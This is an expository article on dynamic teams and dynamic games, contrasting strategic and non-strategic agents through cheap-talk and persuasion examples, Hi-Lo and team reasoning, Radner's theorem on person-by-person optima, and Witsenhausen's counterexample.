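# Dynamic teams and dynamic games: strategic and non-strategic agents in one framework

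## What separates a team from a game, and a strategic agent from a non-strategic one?

Dynamic teams and dynamic games are mathematical models of several agents who act over time in a changing environment, with different information. The agents in a team share one objective, while each agent in a game pursues its own payoff. Engineers use the team model for systems with many separate controllers, such as a large power grid with several coupled generators (Mahajan and Yüksel, *Team Decision Theory*). Economists use the game model for firms that compete in the same market.

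A second distinction is whether the agents know each other's strategies. An agent's strategy is the rule that gives its action in every situation it might face. In *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I*, Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018) call an agent non-strategic if the other agents know its strategy. The companion paper, *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (2018), covers strategic agents, which keep their strategies to themselves and so may depart from what the others expect. This distinction is separate from whether the agents want the same thing, and the two papers use a single model for both.

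### The common model

There are $N$ agents and $T$ periods. The state of the world in period $t$ is $X_t$, agent $i$'s action is $A_t^i$, and $A_t$ without the superscript stands for everyone's actions together. The state moves according to

$$X_{t+1} = f_t(X_t, A_t, W_t^x),$$

where $W_t^x$ is random noise. Next period's state therefore depends on the present state, on what all the agents do, and on chance. Before acting, each agent makes a private observation $Y_t^i$, and all of them make a common observation $Z_t$:

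$$Y_t^i = O_t^i(X_t, A_{t-1}, W_t^i), \qquad Z_t = O_t^c(X_t, A_{t-1}, W_t^c).$$

Both observations depend on the current state, the previous period's actions and further noise. The noise terms are independent of one another and of the initial state, and every variable takes finitely many values.

What the agents know divides along the same line. The common information $C_t = Z_{1:t}$ is the whole record of common observations up to time $t$. The private information $P_t^i$ is whatever agent $i$ remembers of its own observations and actions beyond that record. The agents forget nothing. A strategy $g^i$ assigns to every possible pair $(C_t, P_t^i)$, in every period, an action or a lottery over actions. Write $g$ for the strategies of all the agents and $g^{-i}$ for those of everyone except $i$. Agent $i$'s expected payoff is

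$$J^i(g) = \mathbb{E}^g\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t^i(X_t, A_t)\Big],$$

the sum of its payoffs $u_t^i$ over the periods, averaged over chance. The superscript on $\mathbb{E}^g$ is there because the strategies help to determine the probabilities.

In one of Tavafoghi and colleagues' examples, two controllers act on one plant. The local controller sees the plant's state exactly and sends it to the remote controller over an unreliable channel, which delivers each message with probability $p$. The local controller gets an acknowledgement whenever a message arrives, so both controllers know which messages got through, and those messages are common information. The states lost in transmission remain the local controller's private information. The payoff depends on the plant's state and on both controllers' actions.

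This arrangement of who knows what, and when, is the information structure, and the model covers more information structures than its equations suggest. For example, it can represent agents who learn, after a delay of $d$ periods, what the others saw and did. The common observation can depend only on the current state and the latest actions, so for this case the state must include the last $d$ periods of observations and actions. The state at time $t$ then contains the information that becomes common at time $t$.

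### Shared and separate payoffs

In a team, all the payoff functions $u_t^i$ are the same, so a single number $J(g)$ measures how well the whole set of strategies performs. Radner (2018), an economist who worked out much of the theory, defines a team by common interests and common beliefs, and Mahajan and Yüksel also require the members to agree on the probabilities. This agreement matters because two agents with identical payoff functions but different beliefs about how likely each state is will rank strategies differently, since each uses its own probabilities to calculate the expected payoff. Yüksel and Başar (2024) therefore classify this case as a game in *Stochastic Teams, Games, and Control under Information Constraints*.

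A team optimum is a set of strategies $g^*$ that no other set beats:

$$J(g^*) \ge J(g) \quad \text{for every } g.$$

A person-by-person optimum has to survive a weaker test, in which one member at a time tries to improve the result by changing its own strategy:

$$J(g^*) \ge J(g^i, g^{*-i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } g^i.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that passes this one-at-a-time test when each agent looks only to its own payoff:

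$$J^i(g^*) \ge J^i(g^i, g^{*-i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } g^i.$$

The last two formulas differ only in the superscript on $J$, so a person-by-person optimum is a Nash equilibrium of a game whose players have identical payoffs. Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, because no change to the team's strategies can improve on it, including a change to just one of them. But a person-by-person optimum need not be a team optimum. If two colleagues both wait at the worse of two meeting places, neither can do better by moving alone, but both would gain by moving together.

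When agents have separate payoffs, there is no shared objective $J$, so there is no optimum in the team's sense unless someone adds a common objective, such as the sum of the payoffs. Any comparison between an equilibrium and "the team's optimum" depends on which objective is chosen.

### Actions that carry information

In *Team decision theory and information structures in optimal control problems*, Ho and Chu (1972) call a team static if each member's information depends only on chance, and dynamic if it also depends on what other members have done. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of periods. Forecasters who take a reading every day face a static problem, however long they continue, if their decisions don't affect anyone's readings. Two people who each act once face a dynamic problem if the second observes the first one's action, even imperfectly. The model above is dynamic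 in general, because past actions enter both observation functions, directly and through the state.

When one agent's action affects what another observes, the action can carry a message, and what it conveys depends on the sender's strategy. Control theorists call this signalling. Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 sees $X$ and plays 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only that action, which is a 1. If agent 1's rule is to copy $X$, then $X$ is certainly 1. If the rule is to copy $X$ four times in five and play the opposite otherwise, Bayes' rule puts the probability of $X = 1$ at 0.8. If agent 1 always plays 1, agent 2 learns nothing and the probability stays at 0.5.

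A lone decision-maker with a perfect memory escapes this complication. Its belief about the state depends on what it has seen and done, whatever rule led it to act that way. Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that part of this property survives when there are many agents:

$$\mathbb{P}^{g}(x_t, p_t^{-i} \mid h_t^i) = \mathbb{P}^{g^{-i}}(x_t, p_t^{-i} \mid h_t^i).$$

Here $h_t^i$ is everything agent $i$ knows at time $t$, and the formula gives its belief about the state and about the others' private information. The right-hand side depends on the other agents' strategies but not on agent $i$'s own. An agent therefore needs some view of how the others behave to interpret what it sees, so it matters whether it knows their strategies or has to guess them.

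### Known and private strategies

Non-strategic agents compute their beliefs from $g$, the strategies actually in use. But agent 2 may know agent 1's full strategy and still be unable to predict agent 1's next action, because the strategy takes agent 1's private information as input.

Strategic agents do not know the actual strategies $g$. Tavafoghi and colleagues follow Nash in assuming that the agents share a prediction $g^*$ of everyone's strategy and use it to interpret each other's behaviour. In the example with $X$, suppose agent 2 predicts that agent 1 copies $X$, but agent 1 always plays 1. Agent 2 will be certain that $X$ is 1 and will be wrong half the time. If agent 1 had changed its rule openly, agent 2 would have ignored the signal. A prediction is credible only if no agent wants to depart from it. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium formalises this condition, including for beliefs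 after events that the prediction had ruled out.

The plant with its two controllers can illustrate all four combinations. Only the owners of the controllers change, and who can read the programs.

| | The others know the strategy (non-strategic agents) | The strategy is private (strategic agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payoff | One firm owns both controllers, and its engineers write the two programs together. This is the standard dynamic team. | One firm owns both controllers, but neither engineer can read the other's program. Nobody gains by misleading the other, though they may fail to coordinate. |
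| Separate payoffs | Two firms own one controller each, and both have published their programs. Their interests differ, but neither can deceive the other about its rule. | Two firms own one controller each and keep the programs secret. This is the standard dynamic game. |

Agents that follow published programs are non-strategic even if their payoffs differ, a case that is easy to overlook. Tavafoghi and colleagues state that non-strategic agents "may have different utilities over time", and how widely their theorems apply depends on this. One theorem shows that, for any set of strategies, there is another that gives every agent the same expected payoff but uses only a compressed record of what each agent knows and a random signal that all of them can see. This theorem holds for any payoffs, but their procedure for computing a global optimum applies only to teams because it needs a single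 objective to maximise.

The firm whose engineers cannot read each other's programs is still close to an ordinary team. If both engineers expect the same team optimum, neither can raise $J$ by changing their own program alone, and predicting the other's program correctly is as good as knowing it. The firm can fall short of the team optimum when the engineers expect different optima, or when both expect a poor person-by-person optimum that neither can improve alone.

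The two categories nearly coincide, which is probably why many texts use "team" and "non-strategic" interchangeably. Groves observed in *Econometrica* in 1973 that standard team problems involve no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest. Tavafoghi and colleagues also conflate the two ideas when they infer that each agent's strategy in a dynamic game is private because each agent has its own objective. This doesn't follow, because a firm that wants only its own profit can publish its pricing rule, and a regulator can hold it to the rule. Separate payoffs give an agent a motive to deviate in private, but whether it can do so depends on what the others can see.

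Other literatures use the words differently. According to *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018), authors generally call agents strategic when they maximise their own utility given explicit probabilistic beliefs about what others will do, and nonstrategic when they follow a fixed, known decision rule, often truth-telling. In both this usage and that of Tavafoghi and colleagues, a non-strategic agent follows a known rule. But a non-strategic agent in Tavafoghi and colleagues' sense need not be naive. Its designers may have carefully tuned its rule to its own payoff, and it is still non-strategic if the other agents know the rule.

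### From Marschak to the joint treatments

The theory of teams began in economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed studying the team, "a particularly simple form of organization", as a first step towards a theory of organisations. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) set out the mathematics in a discussion paper the same year, and the published version followed in 1962. Radner later placed the theory midway between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and the theory of games.

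Ho and Chu remarked in 1972 that the early results were mostly about static teams. Control engineers took up the dynamic case. Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) refuted a common conjecture that linear controllers are always optimal in linear problems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. His 1971 survey discussed why some information structures make optimal control so hard. Ho and Chu showed that the decision-makers in a causal system are partially ordered by precedence, and they treated teams with linear information, quadratic payoffs and Gaussian uncertainty. Ho, Kastner and Wong (1978) set out to unify team theory with market signalling in economics and Shannon's theory of information, two subjects that had seemed unrelated to it.

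Work on games was under way by then. *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (Başar, 2026), a personal retrospective, traces the modern subject to three papers. A. W. Starr and Y.-C. Ho, who also worked on the team papers, wrote two of them in 1969, on Nash equilibrium in games where one player's gain need not be another's loss. M. Simaan and J. B. Cruz wrote the third in 1973, on games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader has its own payoff and the follower knows its strategy, so under the classification introduced decades later, the leader is a non-strategic agent with a separate payoff.

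In 1974 Başar found a class of games that can be turned into teams by transforming the players' objectives until they are all identical. If the resulting team has a unique person-by-person optimum that is also the team optimum, the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Başar and Cruz (1982) surveyed team, Nash and leader-follower solutions under several information structures.

Progress came later on games in which the players know different things. Başar still calls them "extremely challenging" in general, because each player tries to work out what the others know that might be useful while the others do the same, which creates a regress. He mentions a few exceptions in which one can split the players' information into common and private parts and recast the game as one with common information only. Tavafoghi and colleagues also build on that split, and they keep the model fixed while switching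 the agents from non-strategic to strategic. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) combines team and game problems by studying competing teams whose members cooperate. One of its motivating cases is a DARPA radio contest in which transceivers cooperated to maximise their own network's throughput against rival networks.

Team theory and game theory differ even when they are treated together. Yüksel and Başar cover both in one book, but they warn in the preface that even the most elementary arguments about the role of information in teams do not always hold in games.

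## How much can the distinction change in one small example?

A single exchange between a sender and a receiver can fill all four cells of the table. The state $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees $x$ and sends a message $m$, which can be any number and costs nothing. The receiver sees only the message and then picks a number $a$. The receiver wants $a$ to match the state, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by a fixed amount $b$ that both of them know. Each tries to keep its own cost low:

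$$\text{receiver: } (a-x)^2, \qquad \text{sender: } (a-x-b)^2.$$

With $b=0$ the two are a team. With $b=0.1$ they are more like head office and a division manager who reports how much money a project needs and would like slightly more. The example comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper that started the study of what economists call cheap talk. These are the expected costs in each cell:

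| | Strategy known | Strategy private |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal ($b=0$) | Full revelation. Both costs are 0. | Full revelation is possible, but so is an equilibrium that conveys nothing, at a cost of 1/12 (about 0.083) to each. |
| Different goals ($b=0.1$) | Full revelation. The receiver's cost is 0 and the sender's is 0.01. | At most two messages, split at $x=0.3$. The receiver's cost is about 0.031 and the sender's about 0.041. |

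One calculation underlies all four. The receiver does best to pick the average state given the message, $a=\mathbb{E}[x \mid m]$, so its expected cost is the variance that remains after the message, averaged over messages. Call this $V$. The sender's expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-x-b)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(a-x)^2] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}[a-x] + b^2 = V + b^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because the receiver's choices are right on average. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course on game theory, that both sides therefore prefer more accurate communication, whatever $b$ is. A sender with $b=0.1$ may still withhold information, because the formula applies only if the receiver interprets the messages correctly. A sender with a private strategy can change what it sends while the receiver's interpretation stays the same, and then the middle term need not be zero.

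### A shared goal

If the two can agree on their strategies, the sender can report $m=x$ and the receiver can set $a=m$. Both costs are then zero, and a squared error can't be negative, so this is a team optimum. There are many others. For example, the sender could report $1-x$ and the receiver could subtract the report from 1. Any code works if both sides know it and it gives each state its own message.

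Without an agreement, the sender and receiver may use different codes. If the sender reports $1-x$ and the receiver picks the reported number, the average cost is $\int_0^1(1-2x)^2\,dx = 1/3$. The receiver would do better to ignore the message and always pick 1/2, which gives an average cost of 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution.

That mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either side would want to change. But it can be an equilibrium for the receiver to ignore the messages. If the sender picks messages at random, without regard to $x$, and the receiver always picks 1/2, neither gains by changing alone, because the messages carry no information and the receiver doesn't use them. Economists call this babbling. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, note that a cheap-talk game always has such an equilibrium. It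 is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If the sender's random messages cover the whole range, no message is off-path, so there are no unreasonable beliefs to rule out.

Many equilibria lie between babbling and full revelation. The sender can divide the range into $N$ equal intervals and report only which one contains the state, which gives a cost of $1/(12N^2)$, or about 0.021 with two intervals. All of these equilibria are person-by-person optima, but they are worse than the team optimum.

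### Different goals and a private strategy

Now let $b=0.1$, and suppose the receiver predicts honest reports and sets $a=m$. A sender that sees $x=0.5$ will report 0.6 and get the action it wants. The receiver's prediction is then wrong, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. A fixed discount doesn't help either, because if the receiver subtracts 0.1 from every report, the sender will add 0.2.

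Coarse messages can survive because they leave no room for a small exaggeration. Suppose the sender says "low" when the state is below some cut $c$ and "high" when it is above. The receiver picks the middle of the interval it hears about, which is $c/2$ after "low" and $(1+c)/2$ after "high". The sender wants the action $x+b$, so it prefers whichever of the two actions lies closer to that. At the cut it must be indifferent, since otherwise senders just to one side of the cut would switch messages. The sender's preferred action at the cut therefore lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

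$$c+b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{1}{2}-2b.$$

With $b=0.1$ the cut is at 0.3 and the receiver picks either 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at the cut wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The state falls in an interval of width $w$ with probability $w$, and the variance within it is $w^2/12$, so

$$V=\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}\approx 0.031.$$

The sender's cost is 0.01 higher, about 0.041. The "low" message is more precise, which makes sense because a manager who always wants more money is easier to believe when asking for little.

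A third message doesn't fit. Wolitzky applies the same indifference condition to every cut and gets

$$c_{n+1} = 2c_n - c_{n-1} + 4b,$$

which means that each interval is wider than the one below it by $4b$. The widths of $N$ intervals then add up to 1 only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. For three intervals $b$ must be below 1/12, and for two it must be below 1/4. At $b=1/4$ the cut reaches zero. From there on the sender conveys nothing, the receiver always picks 1/2, and its cost is 1/12. In the other direction, communication improves gradually as the goals converge. With $b=0.01$ there is room for seven messages, and the receiver's cost falls to about 0.0033.

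Every equilibrium in this example divides the states into intervals, so a cleverer code cannot do better. Take any two actions $a_1<a_2$ that the receiver sometimes picks. The sender prefers $a_1$ in every state below $(a_1+a_2)/2-b$ and $a_2$ in every state above it. The receiver picks $a_1$ as the average of states that all lie below this threshold, so $a_1$ lies below it too, and rearranging gives $a_2-a_1>2b$. There can therefore be only finitely many actions, each for its own interval of states. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a broad class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof of the theorem. Sarıtaş and colleagues extended the interval result for quadratic costs to any distribution of a one-dimensional state.

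The result depends on the state being continuous and having a single dimension. The common model described earlier allows only finitely many values, and if the state could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, honest reporting would be an equilibrium at $b=0.1$. The smallest possible exaggeration would raise the action by 0.25 and leave it 0.15 above what the sender wants, while honesty leaves it only 0.1 below. Sarıtaş and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the sender has a bias of 0.3 on the first dimension and none on the second, and fully reveals the second while conveying nothing about the first.

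Babbling remains an equilibrium at $b=0.1$, but both sides do worse in it than in the two-message equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which assumes a tiny chance that the sender is a non-strategic type that always reports the truth, and a tiny chance that the receiver is a non-strategic type that always believes the report. If, in addition, higher states never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions, only the most informative equilibrium survives in this example as those chances shrink to zero.

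### Different goals and a known strategy

With $b$ still at 0.1, the sender now publishes its strategy before it sees the state and cannot depart from it afterwards. The receiver works out $\mathbb{E}[x \mid m]$ from that strategy, so the sender's cost is $V+b^2$ whatever strategy it publishes. The sender therefore does best by revealing the state, which makes $V$ zero. The receiver's cost falls from 0.031 to 0 and the sender's from 0.041 to 0.01.

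The goals, information and available messages are the same as before. In every state the sender still wants the action to be 0.1 higher, and after seeing $x$ it would break its own rule if it could. But exaggerating under a published rule achieves nothing, because if the rule is to report $x+0.1$, the receiver subtracts 0.1. The action must average 1/2 over all states whatever the rule is, so the sender's expected loss always includes $b^2$. The sender can influence only accuracy, which both players want. Sarıtaş and colleagues, who call this the Stackelberg (leader-follower) version of the game, observe that announcing the rule effectively turns the game into a team problem. The size of the bias no longer matters, so a sender with $b=10$ would reveal everything under a published rule, whereas a sender with a private strategy reveals nothing even at $b=1/4$.

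Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study committed senders in general and describe the resulting situation as "effectively nonstrategic". They point out that the sender's announcement fixes what the messages mean, which rules out babbling. Their examples of real commitment include schools with a fixed grading policy and medical researchers who must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone.

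The sum of the two costs is smallest, at 0.005, when the action is $x+b/2$, halfway between what the two sides want. The sum is about 0.072 when the sender's strategy is private and 0.01 when it is published, so publishing it closes more than nine-tenths of the gap to the minimum. The rest of the gap remains because the receiver still picks the action it likes best.

The costs also depend on whose strategy is public. Suppose the receiver, instead of the sender, commits to accepting any number the sender names up to 0.9. The sender names $x+0.1$, or 0.9 if that is lower. The receiver's cost is then about 0.0087 and the sender's about 0.0027. Both are far below the costs with private strategies, but the sender now does better than the receiver. Economists call such arrangements delegation. A leader that sees both the follower's information and action can sometimes reach its own optimum, as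 Başar showed for quadratic games with Gaussian noise.

A sender's ability to prove facts about its state can replace commitment. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, Sobel (2007) considers a sender that can prove its state is at least as high as it really is. Full revelation is then the only outcome, even if the sender's strategy is private. A sender with the highest state proves it, so the receiver infers that any sender who proves less has a lower state. The same reasoning then applies to the next state down.

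### When a committed sender still holds back

Full revelation in the third cell depends on the sender's bias being the same in every state. Suppose instead that the sender's preferred action is $\alpha x+\beta$, so that it may want the action to respond more or less strongly to the state than the receiver does. The same expansion as before gives

$$\text{sender's expected cost} = (2\alpha-1)\,V + \text{a constant}.$$

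The example above has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=b$. The sender wants $V$ to be as small as possible and reveals everything if $\alpha$ is above 1/2, but wants $V$ to be as large as possible and reveals nothing if $\alpha$ is below 1/2. A sender with $\alpha=0.3$ wants the action to move by only 0.3 when the state moves by 1. An informed receiver overreacts by 0.7 and an uninformed one underreacts by 0.3, so the sender prefers an uninformed receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow derive this all-or-nothing result for a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The fixed part of the bias, $\beta$, does not affect how much the lobbyist reveals.

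Partial disclosure can be best when the receiver's action jumps instead of changing smoothly. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation clears 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and implicates the other 30 along with all the guilty. Exactly half of the implicated defendants are then guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she acquitted everyone. With a private strategy, the prosecutor would always assert guilt and the judge would always acquit, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of commitment in this example.

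The answer also changes if the bias $b$ varies and only the sender knows its value. The middle term in the sender's cost becomes $-2\,\mathbb{E}[b(a-x)]$, so the sender can lower its cost by making the action high when $b$ is high. It therefore publishes a rule that mixes $b$ into the message. When $x$ and $b$ are independent and Gaussian, mixing in a little of $b$ always lowers the sender's cost, because the gain is proportional to the amount mixed in, while the loss of accuracy is proportional to the square of that amount. Many studies of committed senders assume a secret Gaussian bias, according to *Quadratic Signaling Games with Channel Combining Ratio* (2021), so their results don't carry over to a fixed, public $b$.

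If the channel adds noise, even a team cannot achieve full revelation. Sarıtaş and colleagues analyse a Gaussian state, Gaussian noise and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of the transmitted signal. When $\lambda$ is at least the ratio of the state's variance to the noise's variance, no equilibrium conveys any information. For smaller $\lambda$, an informative equilibrium with linear strategies exists for every $b$, even when the strategies are private, so there is no counterpart to the cut-off at $b=1/4$. The penalty discourages large signals, which limits exaggeration.

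Commitment can also be partial. In an experiment that Frechette (2017) presented, the sender chooses a strategy that the receiver will see, then learns the colour of a ball and may privately revise its choice. The message comes from the announced strategy with probability $\rho$ and from the revision otherwise. When messages are unverifiable, $\rho=0$ gives cheap talk and $\rho=1$ gives persuasion by a fully committed sender, so $\rho$ measures how far the sender is from being a strategic agent.

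The contrast persists when the exchange is repeated. In *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria*, Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2017) let the sender observe a new state at each stage and report on it. If the strategies are private, the last stage always has the interval form, and under further conditions so do all the earlier ones. If the sender announces its strategy first, it reveals everything at every stage. Neither side's actions affect the next state in that model. In Sun and Nayyar's (2025) *Optimal Messaging Strategy for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, a designer commits to a rule for its messages, and both the designer and the agent who receives them can influence the state. The designer wants the best rule for itself that keeps the agent willing to follow a given strategy at every time and for every possible common information.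 If the common belief doesn't depend on anyone's strategy, the designer can find this rule by solving a series of linear programs backwards from the last period.

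## If all agents share one objective, is it enough that each responds best to the others?

It is not enough, even when agents observe nothing and act only once. In the game Hi-Lo, two team members each choose High or Low without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ.

The team optimum is (High, High). Like every team optimum, it is also a Nash equilibrium. (Low, Low) is an equilibrium too, because a member who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1.

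In a third equilibrium, both members randomise, choosing High with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first member randomises only if High and Low give the same expected payoff, so $2q = 1-q$ and $q = 1/3$. By the same reasoning, $p = 1/3$. The members then choose differently with probability 4/9, and their expected payoff is 2/3, less than the 1 they would get if both chose Low.

The expected payoff is $J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If the members move away from 1/3 by $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it becomes

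$$J = \tfrac{2}{3} + 3\varepsilon\delta.$$

A member who moves alone doesn't change the payoff, but if both move in the same direction, even slightly, it rises. (Low, Low) is harder to leave, because if both members raise their probability of High from 0 to $t$, the payoff becomes $1-2t+3t^2$, which is below 1 until $t$ passes 2/3.

### "What should we do?"

In standard game theory, each member asks what to do given what the other will probably do. A member who expects Low should choose Low, so this reasoning cannot rule out (Low, Low), although High seems the obvious choice to almost everyone. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that rational team members instead ask "What should we do?" The members look for the combination of actions that is best for the team, which in Hi-Lo is (High, High), and then each does their own part.

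Critics object that team reasoning assumes the coordination it should explain. Suppose the other member reasons as part of a team with probability $r$ and otherwise chooses Low. High is the better choice only if $2r > 1-r$, so $r$ must exceed 1/3. A member therefore needs some confidence that the other is also reasoning as part of a team, which is hard to distinguish from confidence that the other will choose High.

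In Sugden's version, people use team reasoning only if they have assurance that the others do too. Bacharach thought it depended on how people frame their situation, and his more cautious team reasoner allows for members who don't see themselves as a team. Both versions avoid recklessness, but people still need some basis for confidence that the others will reason as a team, such as shared experience. The objection seems right if team reasoning is supposed to follow from individual rationality. It has less force if team reasoning is a separate way that people actually make decisions.

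Team reasoning is also not enough when several optima tie. In the sender-receiver example, reporting $x$ and reporting $1-x$ are equally good codes, so a team that asks what "we" should do still needs a convention to choose between them. An engineer who writes all the programs can solve both problems by picking one optimum and programming every agent to follow it.

### When best responses are enough

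Radner proved in 1962 that a large class of static teams has no bad person-by-person optima. Let $\omega$ stand for everything that chance decides. Member $i$ sees $y^i(\omega)$ and takes the action $u^i = g^i(y^i)$, and the team wants to minimise the expected value $J(g)$ of a cost $c(\omega, u)$. The theorem has these conditions:

- Nobody's action affects what anyone sees.
- Each action can be any real number or vector, and for every $\omega$ the cost is differentiable and convex in all the actions jointly.
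- The expected cost has a finite lower bound and is finite at the strategies in question. It also stays finite for small changes around them, so that one can differentiate inside the expectation.

Every person-by-person optimum is then a team optimum.

The proof starts from the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. If $g^*$ is a person-by-person optimum with actions $u^*$, and $u$ are the actions under any other strategies $g$, then

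$$c(\omega,u) \ge c(\omega,u^*) + \sum_i \frac{\partial c}{\partial u^i}(\omega,u^*)\,(u^i-u^{*i}).$$

Now average over $\omega$. The difference $u^i-u^{*i}$ depends only on $y^i$, so one can first average the derivative over everything that member $i$ doesn't know:

$$J(g) \ge J(g^*) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u^i}\,\Big|\,y^i\right]\big(g^i(y^i)-g^{*i}(y^i)\big)\right].$$

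The inner expectation is zero for every member, since otherwise that member could lower the cost by slightly adjusting only its own action. The sum is therefore zero, so $J(g) \ge J(g^*)$ even if $g$ changes everyone's strategy at once.

For example, suppose two forecasters want the sum of their reports to match a quantity $x$. Each sees $x$ plus an error of its own, and $x$ and the two errors are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A forecaster working alone would report half of what it sees. If both do that, the sum responds too strongly to the observations, and the average squared error is 1/2. If one forecaster reports $a$ times its observation, the other's best response is to report $(1-a)/2$ times its own, so each responds best to the other when both use the multiplier 1/3. The average squared error is then 1/3. By Radner's theorem, no other strategies do better. This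 is easy to check here because a third of the sum of the two observations is the best estimate of $x$ given both.

The convexity has to hold jointly in all the members' choices. In Hi-Lo the payoff is linear in $p$ and linear in $q$, but the product $3pq$ gives it the shape of a saddle. Differentiability matters too. The convex cost $2|u^1-u^2| + |u^1+u^2-2|$ is 2 when both actions are 0. A member who moves alone to a small positive $d$ lowers the second term by $d$ but raises the first by $2d$, so neither will move, even though the cost would be 0 if both moved to 1.

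### How signalling breaks the argument

The proof compares $g$ with $g^*$ at the same observations. If one member's action affects what another sees, a new strategy also changes the observations, so the comparison is no longer valid.

The expected cost can then fail to be convex in the strategies even though the cost is convex in the actions. In the sender-receiver example, both codes have zero cost. Averaging the two senders' rules gives a sender that always reports 1/2, and averaging the receivers' rules, $m$ and $1-m$, gives a receiver that always picks 1/2. The averaged strategies have an expected cost of 1/12, the same as the uninformative equilibrium, but if the expected cost were convex in the strategies, they would also have zero cost. Convexity fails because the receiver's action is $g^2(g^1(x))$, with one strategy inside the other. For this reason Tavafoghi and colleagues describe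 dynamic teams as non-convex problems in general. A method that improves one agent's strategy at a time may stop at a poor person-by-person optimum.

Many dynamic teams can be turned into static ones, but Radner's theorem generally still doesn't apply. Suppose an agent observes $y = x_1 + v$, where earlier agents have influenced $x_1$ and $v$ is standard Gaussian noise. We can treat $y$ as standard Gaussian noise that nobody influences if we multiply the cost by $\exp(x_1y - x_1^2/2)$, the ratio of the true probability density to the assumed one. The information is now static, but a quadratic cost multiplied by this exponential generally lacks the convexity that the theorem requires. Charalambous and Ahmed (2013), in *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems*, use the same method in continuous time. They prove that person-by-person optimality implies team optimality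 if certain convexity conditions hold globally, but they warn that the static version may be no easier to solve.

Signalling doesn't matter if each agent already knows everything known to the agents whose actions affect its observations, because it can then work out those actions from their strategies. Ho and Chu showed that linear strategies are optimal in such teams if the cost is quadratic and the uncertainty is Gaussian.

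### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Witsenhausen's example of 1968 is about the smallest team in which this condition fails. A state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and adds $u_1$ to it. The second controller sees the new state only through standard Gaussian noise $v$, and subtracts $u_2$:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2.$$

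Together they want to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[k^2u_1^2 + x_2^2\right].$$

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second acts without penalty but doesn't know the state exactly. If the second also knew $x_0$, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract $x_0$, and the cost would be zero.

Most studies use $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$. Setting the state to zero at once then costs $0.04 \times 25 = 1$. If the first controller does nothing, the second is left with an estimation error of $25/26 \approx 0.962$. The best linear strategies lower the total cost only slightly, to 0.96. Zhu and Başar (2026) point out in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that two linear strategies of the first controller can tie for best. With the standard numbers, one keeps 95.8% of the state and the other 4.2%.

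In a review for the problem's fortieth anniversary, Ho noted that the linear solution is a person-by-person optimum. If either controller is linear, the other's best response is linear too. Suppose the first controller multiplies the state by $\lambda$ and the second multiplies its observation by $\mu$. Each is a best response to the other when

$$\mu = \frac{25\lambda^2}{1+25\lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.04}{0.04+(1-\mu)^2}.$$

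These equations have three solutions. Two are the tied optima, and the third has $\lambda \approx 0.303$ and a cost of about 1.18, which is higher than the cost of setting the state to zero. The third solution resembles the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo in that it is a compromise between two better arrangements, and neither member can improve on it by deviating alone.

Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, write the person-by-person conditions for arbitrary strategies as two coupled integral equations and prove that they have a unique solution. All three linear pairs are person-by-person optima at the standard parameters, so the uniqueness result must rest on restrictions that exclude some of these cases.

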